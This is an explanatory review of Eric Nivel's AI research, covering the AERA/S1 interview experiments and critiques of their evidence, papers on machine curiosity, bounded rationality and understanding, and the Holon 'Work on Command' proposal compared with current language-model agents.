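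They supplemented the inspection with t-pattern analysis, a method for finding recurring sequences of events with similar timing. Trained coders mark the events in a recording, such as a question, a glance at the table or a hand picking something up. Software then looks for pairs in which the second event follows the first after a similar interval more often than expected by chance. It treats each pair as a single event and searches again to build longer patterns.

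The analysis compared three situations: two humans together, S1 interviewing a human, and a human interviewing S1. In the second experiment, a question followed by a reply was the most frequent pattern in all three, with similar timing. A longer pattern of 49 events also appeared in all three and covered 77% of the combined time. The human pair produced somewhat more complex patterns than S1, which Nivel and colleagues attributed to S1's smaller repertoire.

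This is reasonable evidence that S1 had learned the interview's rhythm of question and reply. It has little bearing on whether its answers were correct, because a wrong answer given on time fits that rhythm just as well.

The significance levels are also inconsistent. Nivel and colleagues set the threshold for a pattern at 0.0005 unless otherwise noted. They repeat that figure in the caption to a list of patterns from the first experiment, but the list gives levels of 0.005 and 0.05. The difference matters because the method searches through many candidates. About one candidate in 20 would pass by chance at 0.05, compared with about one in 2,000 at 0.0005. It is plausible without statistical evidence that answers follow questions, but the longer patterns are less secure.

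The work won the 2013 Kurzweil Award, and IIIM also lists a Kurzweil Award from 2012 and an outstanding paper award from the Lisbon conference. These awards are not a substitute for replication by another group with its own participants.

### Did S1 improve itself?

The AERA report has "recursive self-improvement" in its title, but Nivel and colleagues write that although AERA's facility for modelling its own operation was working, S1 did not use it for control in the experiments. One planned use was to find chains of models that always run in the same way and replace them with compiled code, which would be faster but less flexible.

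AERA's method of learning is fixed, so it is limited to the weaker kind of recursion, where better models improve attention and so later learning. S1 may well have benefited from this during its 20 hours, but the published results can't confirm it. They give only a total observation time for each experiment, which doesn't show whether S1 learned new kinds of sentence faster towards the end. Nor do they compare S1 with a version whose attention ignored what it had learned. Nivel and colleagues describe the second experiment's seed as the first one's plus some extra models, and they do not mention carrying over anything S1 had learned about moving blocks. The experiments are evidence that S1 could learn by adding to its own program, but the claim that this learning improves later learning is based on AERA's design.

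### What the project left undone

HUMANOBS achieved much of the interview format in its original plan, but with a much narrower range. S1 could hold a spoken interview with gestures, as either interviewer or interviewee, for about as long as the planned programme. But it worked with 100 words and one topic, and its partner was one of its developers. The plan also included facial expressions, which do not appear among S1's inputs or commands. The project carried out the promised formal analysis but did not compare S1 with an average television host, and the evaluation does not show that S1 reached that standard.

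Nivel and colleagues acknowledge several of AERA's limits. Because it learns only from surprises, it has trouble with causes it cannot observe directly and with relations such as similarity. It also still lacked the curiosity they had proposed adding.

They also write that the work was too recent to show that AERA scales, and that a claim to have achieved self-improvement in general would need such evidence. Their two experiments give some cause for concern about scaling, because the vocabulary grew about eightfold from the first to the second while the observation time grew about 480-fold. Nivel and colleagues attribute the longer observation time to the far greater number of ways in which the longer sentences could vary. Two experiments are too few to establish a trend, but ordinary conversation varies far more than an interview about bottles and cans, so learning it could take much more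 observation.

There is also little evidence of generality. Nivel and colleagues infer that S1 and its successors could take on a vast number of tasks, because AERA's representations are not specific to any subject. But both S1 experiments involved two people talking across a desk. Other teams in the project studied the video games Pong and Sokoban, but they used their own architectures.

In the architecture document, Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that AERA makes its best effort to achieve its goals but cannot guarantee success, which they call "a severe limitation" for mission-critical applications. Such applications would require assurance that the system performs as intended and never violates its designers' constraints. Although the designers had prevented AERA from rewriting its motivations, they write that significant work remained before they could offer that assurance.

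## What has Nivel worked on since HUMANOBS?

After HUMANOBS, Nivel published with Thórisson's group until 2016, and next published in 2022, with a different team, on a new system called Holon. The only public record of Nivel's posts in these years is the affiliations printed on papers, which don't include job titles: Reykjavik University in 2013, IIIM in 2016, and an organisation called General Systems Theory in 2022. The 2022 paper does not explain what General Systems Theory is. It may be a company, since the paper includes a "value proposition" and discusses at length what downtime costs a business.

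The bibliographic listing has no entries between 2016 and 2022 or after 2022. No public source says when Nivel left IIIM or what Nivel has done since the 2022 publications.

In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview from the start of this period, Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that Replicode was "developed mostly by Eric Nivel". Steunebrink was a colleague of Nivel's on HUMANOBS, working at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, so his statement is better evidence of who built the language than the order of names on a report.

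### Why should a machine be curious?

AERA learned only when something unexpected happened, and its designers wanted it to seek out things to learn. In *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues (2013) derive the motive for doing so from a system's limited resources. Nivel is the fourth of the paper's five authors.

They first object that many theories of intelligence ignore resource limits. AIXI, a mathematical model of ideal decision-making, cannot be computed. Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, provably reaches the best policy under certain assumptions, but the proof puts no limit on how long that takes. A real machine has limited energy and time, and its input is limited because it cannot observe everything at once. In the paper's terms, a machine that cuts its energy use is efficient, one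 that cuts its time use is effective, and one that compresses its input is learning.

Curiosity is the drive to learn in this sense. The definition comes from Schmidhuber, and it rewards the machine according to how quickly its description of an observation shrinks:

Interestingness ∝ −(change in bits needed to describe the input) / (change in time)

As an invented example, a machine might need 1,000 bits to record a blinking light. Once it detects that the light blinks every two seconds, it needs only 100, and it gets a reward for the saving. It can't shorten its description of a light that blinks at random or one whose pattern it already knows, so it gets no reward from either and stops watching them.

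A machine that knows how to do a task may still be slow at it. Someone who has just learned to tie shoelaces may take ten seconds, then get down to three by practising, without learning anything new about knots. AERA's equivalent of practice is to replace reliable chains of models with faster compiled code and move the originals to disk. To find models reliable enough to compile, the system can use a form of curiosity, looking for models whose reliability is changing quickly and testing them by bringing about the causes they describe.

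This is a drawback for a system that is supposed to examine its own workings, because it cannot inspect the compiled code. Steunebrink and colleagues proposed keeping the original models so that the system could restore them if the compiled version did not work properly.

They divide the machine's time into Work, Play and Dream. During Work it pursues its users' goals and doesn't explore. During Play it explores, with a person near the off switch. When nobody can supervise it, it disconnects from the outside world and Dreams, processing stored events and compiling skills. Supervising Play is a sensible precaution, but it means the machine can explore only when someone has time to watch.

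The paper won the 2013 Kurzweil Prize for Best AGI Idea. It reports no experiment and states that AERA still lacked a way to direct exploration. The 2012 prize went to a design proposal for attention mechanisms by Helgi Páll Helgason, Nivel and Thórisson, so neither prize was for S1's results.

### A good enough answer in time

Nivel is first author of *Anytime Bounded Rationality* (2015), written with Thórisson, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber. The paper applies the same concern with scarcity to individual decisions. Bounded rationality means deciding as well as limited knowledge and time allow. An "anytime" method has a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it, and improves that answer with more time. For example, a delivery robot should take a decent route it has already found if it has only two seconds to choose, but keep looking for a shorter one if it has a minute.

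This is harder for a machine that never stops learning, because each new piece of knowledge is one more thing to consider before the same deadline. The machine could become slower as it learned more. The abstract, reprinted by Thorisson in *Selected Publications & Presentations*, proposes a machine that maintains several courses of action at once, over short and long timescales, and revises them as it learns, so that it can carry one out whenever it has to act. The calculation is "value-driven", like AERA's scheduler.

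### What counts as understanding?

*About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016), Nivel's last paper with Thórisson, defines "understanding", a word that AI researchers use loosely. Under its definition, an agent understands something better the more completely and accurately its models represent the thing's parts, the relations among those parts, and the thing's relations to other things. Nivel is last of the four authors.

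Thórisson and colleagues propose four tests of understanding: whether the agent can predict the thing, achieve goals with it, explain it and recreate it. Prediction is the weakest evidence, because an agent can often predict from correlations without knowing what causes what. Achieving goals normally requires some causal knowledge, but an agent may succeed with a trick. Explanation is stronger evidence, and recreation is perhaps the strongest. They want all four, since any one alone could suggest understanding where there is none.

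They separately define an event's meaning for an agent as the set of its consequences that bear on the agent's goals at that moment. For example, an announcement that the gate has closed for a holiday flight means something different to a passenger on board than to one still in the terminal. AERA works out an event's meaning by running its models forward from each new observation and keeping the predictions that affect its current goals.

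Thórisson and colleagues then apply their tests to S1, the interviewing agent from HUMANOBS. They consider prediction and goal achievement, which they rank as the two easier tests, "clearly demonstrated", and explanation and recreation only partly demonstrated. They argue that S1 partly meets the test for explanation because its models represent causes in a form that people can read. That would help a researcher explain the interview, but S1 does not produce an explanation itself.

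The paper also reports four minor grammatical errors in 73 utterances by S1, about one in 18, whereas the earlier reports had found none. Thórisson and colleagues do not explain the difference. The rate is still low for a system that started with no grammar.

### General intelligence as "Work on Command"

Nivel was second author of the 2022 book *The Road to General Intelligence*, written with Jerry Swan, Neel Kant, Jules Hedges, Timothy Atkinson and Steunebrink. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel summarised the book's position in a workshop paper, *The Holon System* (2022), which appeared in a volume edited by Thórisson.

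They ask what a business would want from an intelligent machine, setting aside the long argument over what intelligence is. Their answer is "Work on Command", the ability to respond at any time to a change in the task or surroundings, such as a new goal or constraint, while reusing what the machine already knows. How general a system is depends on how far it can do this.

In their example, a factory manager tells a machine that is assembling product X to stop at once and start assembling product Y. The manager gives it a specification of Y, most of its old tools and a few new ones, and a list of defects and kinds of waste to avoid.

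Suppose X is a chair and Y is a table. The machine should keep its knowledge of wood, screws and its old drill, since none of that depends on making chairs. It replaces the goal of a finished chair with that of a finished table, and treats the list of defects as constraints on every step. If one of the new tools is a gripper, it needs a model of what the gripper can lift. It then uses its knowledge and the new goals and constraints to calculate a plan and the signals that will carry it out. If a tool breaks later, it recalculates them.

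Most of what Steunebrink and colleagues add to older work on goal-directed machines is in those last steps. The machine stores its knowledge separately from the task, so it keeps that knowledge when the goal changes, and it recombines the two as soon as either changes. It can also express goals using concepts it formed itself. Steunebrink and colleagues call the engineering problem "second-order automation", meaning automating the work that engineers now do to reconfigure a control system.

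### How Holon is meant to work

Holon, the system they designed to meet this standard, shares much with AERA. It learns from surprises and simulates an action before taking it. Its model of the world includes its own memory, battery life and lifting capacity. However, while Nivel and Thórisson had borrowed their definition of autonomy from biology in 2009, Steunebrink and colleagues regard AI as a tool rather than an organism. Deadlines set by users keep Holon from exploring far beyond its task.

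Holon learns a compact language for describing its surroundings, along with an interpreter that uses descriptions in that language to predict and control what happens. When a prediction fails, the system compares it with the outcome and repairs the interpreter. An ordinary neural network learns from its errors during training by making small adjustments to its numerical weights, while Holon's repairs can be symbolic as well as numerical and can apply to a small detail or a whole level of description. Holon can also add a variable to its description of the world, for example when it gets another sensor or forms a new abstraction.

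The other main idea is compositionality, meaning the system can work out the properties of a whole from the properties of its parts. Holon relies on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine and which properties they keep when they do. Steunebrink and colleagues expect compositionality to let the system recombine familiar parts to deal with an unfamiliar situation, and check that a combination of safe steps is still safe.

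One of their safety constraints bars machines from part of the factory floor. If the system has established that none of a robot's possible movements crosses the boundary, it can conclude that no sequence of them will, without trying any. Other properties are harder to establish because the system must also represent how the parts interact. For example, two robots can each stay inside their permitted areas and still collide where the areas overlap.

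Such a check also tests a plan only against the system's model of the factory. If the new gripper is longer than it is in the model, a plan can pass the check and still put the gripper over the line. Holon should then detect the failed prediction and repair its model, but only after it has broken the constraint. Steunebrink had raised much the same objection to machines that rely on proof.

The factory story defines the goal for Holon, but the paper gives no evidence that Holon does any of this in practice. Steunebrink and colleagues say they have implemented it and refer readers to the book for a reference implementation, but they report no trial in a factory or a simulation, no comparison with another system and no measurement of how quickly it responds to a new command.

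### Can a system with fixed weights be general?

Steunebrink and colleagues use the same standard to rule out deep learning, the technology behind today's chatbots. They argue that a deployed system only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which were fixed during training and stay the same however much unfamiliar input arrives. When the task or the surroundings change significantly, people have to retrain the system, which costs money and requires downtime. The researchers conclude that such a system cannot be intelligent in any meaningful sense.

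They were right about the weights, and the language models in general use in 2025 and 2026 still normally run with fixed ones. But a model's behaviour also depends on its context, meaning the instructions, examples and results in its input, so the behaviour can change while the weights stay fixed. In a transformer, the type of network behind most of these models, even the influence of one word on another varies with the input.

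A coding agent built on these models in 2025 or 2026 can write a program, run it, read the error message and try something else, and its user can change the task halfway through. Given the factory manager's message and access to the control software, such an agent could read the table's specification, look up the new tools and write a different assembly program without first being retrained. That is a good part of Work on Command, though the program might not be reliable or quick enough for a moving assembly line.

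This adaptation happens during a task and lasts only as long as the context. Many agents can also save notes or working code and use them in later tasks. These last longer, but they help only if the agent finds the right note and applies it correctly, and they don't make the underlying model more skilled. Improving the model itself usually takes more training, which brings back the drawbacks that Steunebrink and colleagues describe, including the risk that learning one task will damage performance on another.

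It is also hard to treat fixed parts as disqualifying when their own designs have them. AERA has a fixed executive and a changing store of models, and Holon learns by updating the state of its interpreter. A language model with a memory also has a fixed part and a changing part. How well the changing part improves with experience matters more. Holon's design is more demanding here, since every failed prediction should lead to a repair, whereas a language model agent may write down the wrong lesson or none.

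And since they define generality as a matter of degree, an agent that meets part of their standard is general to some degree. Their argument is stronger as a list of things that fixed-weight systems do not guarantee. A constraint in a language model's instructions is just more input, and the model may not follow it. Holon is supposed to check its constraints by reasoning, which would be an advantage if tests showed that it worked.

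### AERA without Nivel

Thórisson's group continued working on AERA. According to OpenAERA, the system is still under development at CADIA and IIIM, with funding from Cisco Systems since 2019, and is now also called the Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture. On an undated staff page, Thórisson mentions using it to study machine understanding, methods of teaching artificial learners and "even the development of ethical values".

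The later papers address problems the 2013 design left open. In 2018 and 2019, Thórisson and various co-authors wrote about cumulative learning, in which a system adds new knowledge without damaging what it already has. Arash Sheikhlar worked with Thórisson on using analogy to apply causal knowledge to new situations, which may help with AERA's trouble with similarity. Others worked on how a system could explain its own decisions and use arguments to choose between plans. Papers on analogy and on planning won prizes at the 2024 AGI conference.

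Nivel is not an author of any of these. *About Understanding* is the latest work with Nivel's name on Thórisson's list of papers, and also in OpenAERA's *Publications*. Author lists would not show unpublished help with the code, but there is no sign that Nivel took part after 2016. Thórisson's list runs to 2024 and OpenAERA's to 2023, so neither covers the group's work in 2025 and 2026.

OpenAERA claims that the system is the only one in existence that can achieve bounded recursive self-improvement. However, its *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for prospective users, says the team has only partially solved many of the engineering problems, including how to coordinate huge numbers of tiny parallel processes to within a few milliseconds.

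IIIM's guide to the current code has a table of 37 functions, with ticks for those that the developers have demonstrated or documented. Eleven have no tick, including resolving a conflict between two predictions and learning a new model when the system unexpectedly achieves a goal. Unexpectedly achieving a goal was one of the two main triggers for learning in the 2013 design. The version that ran S1 may have handled both functions, but the guide gives no demonstration of either in the current version.
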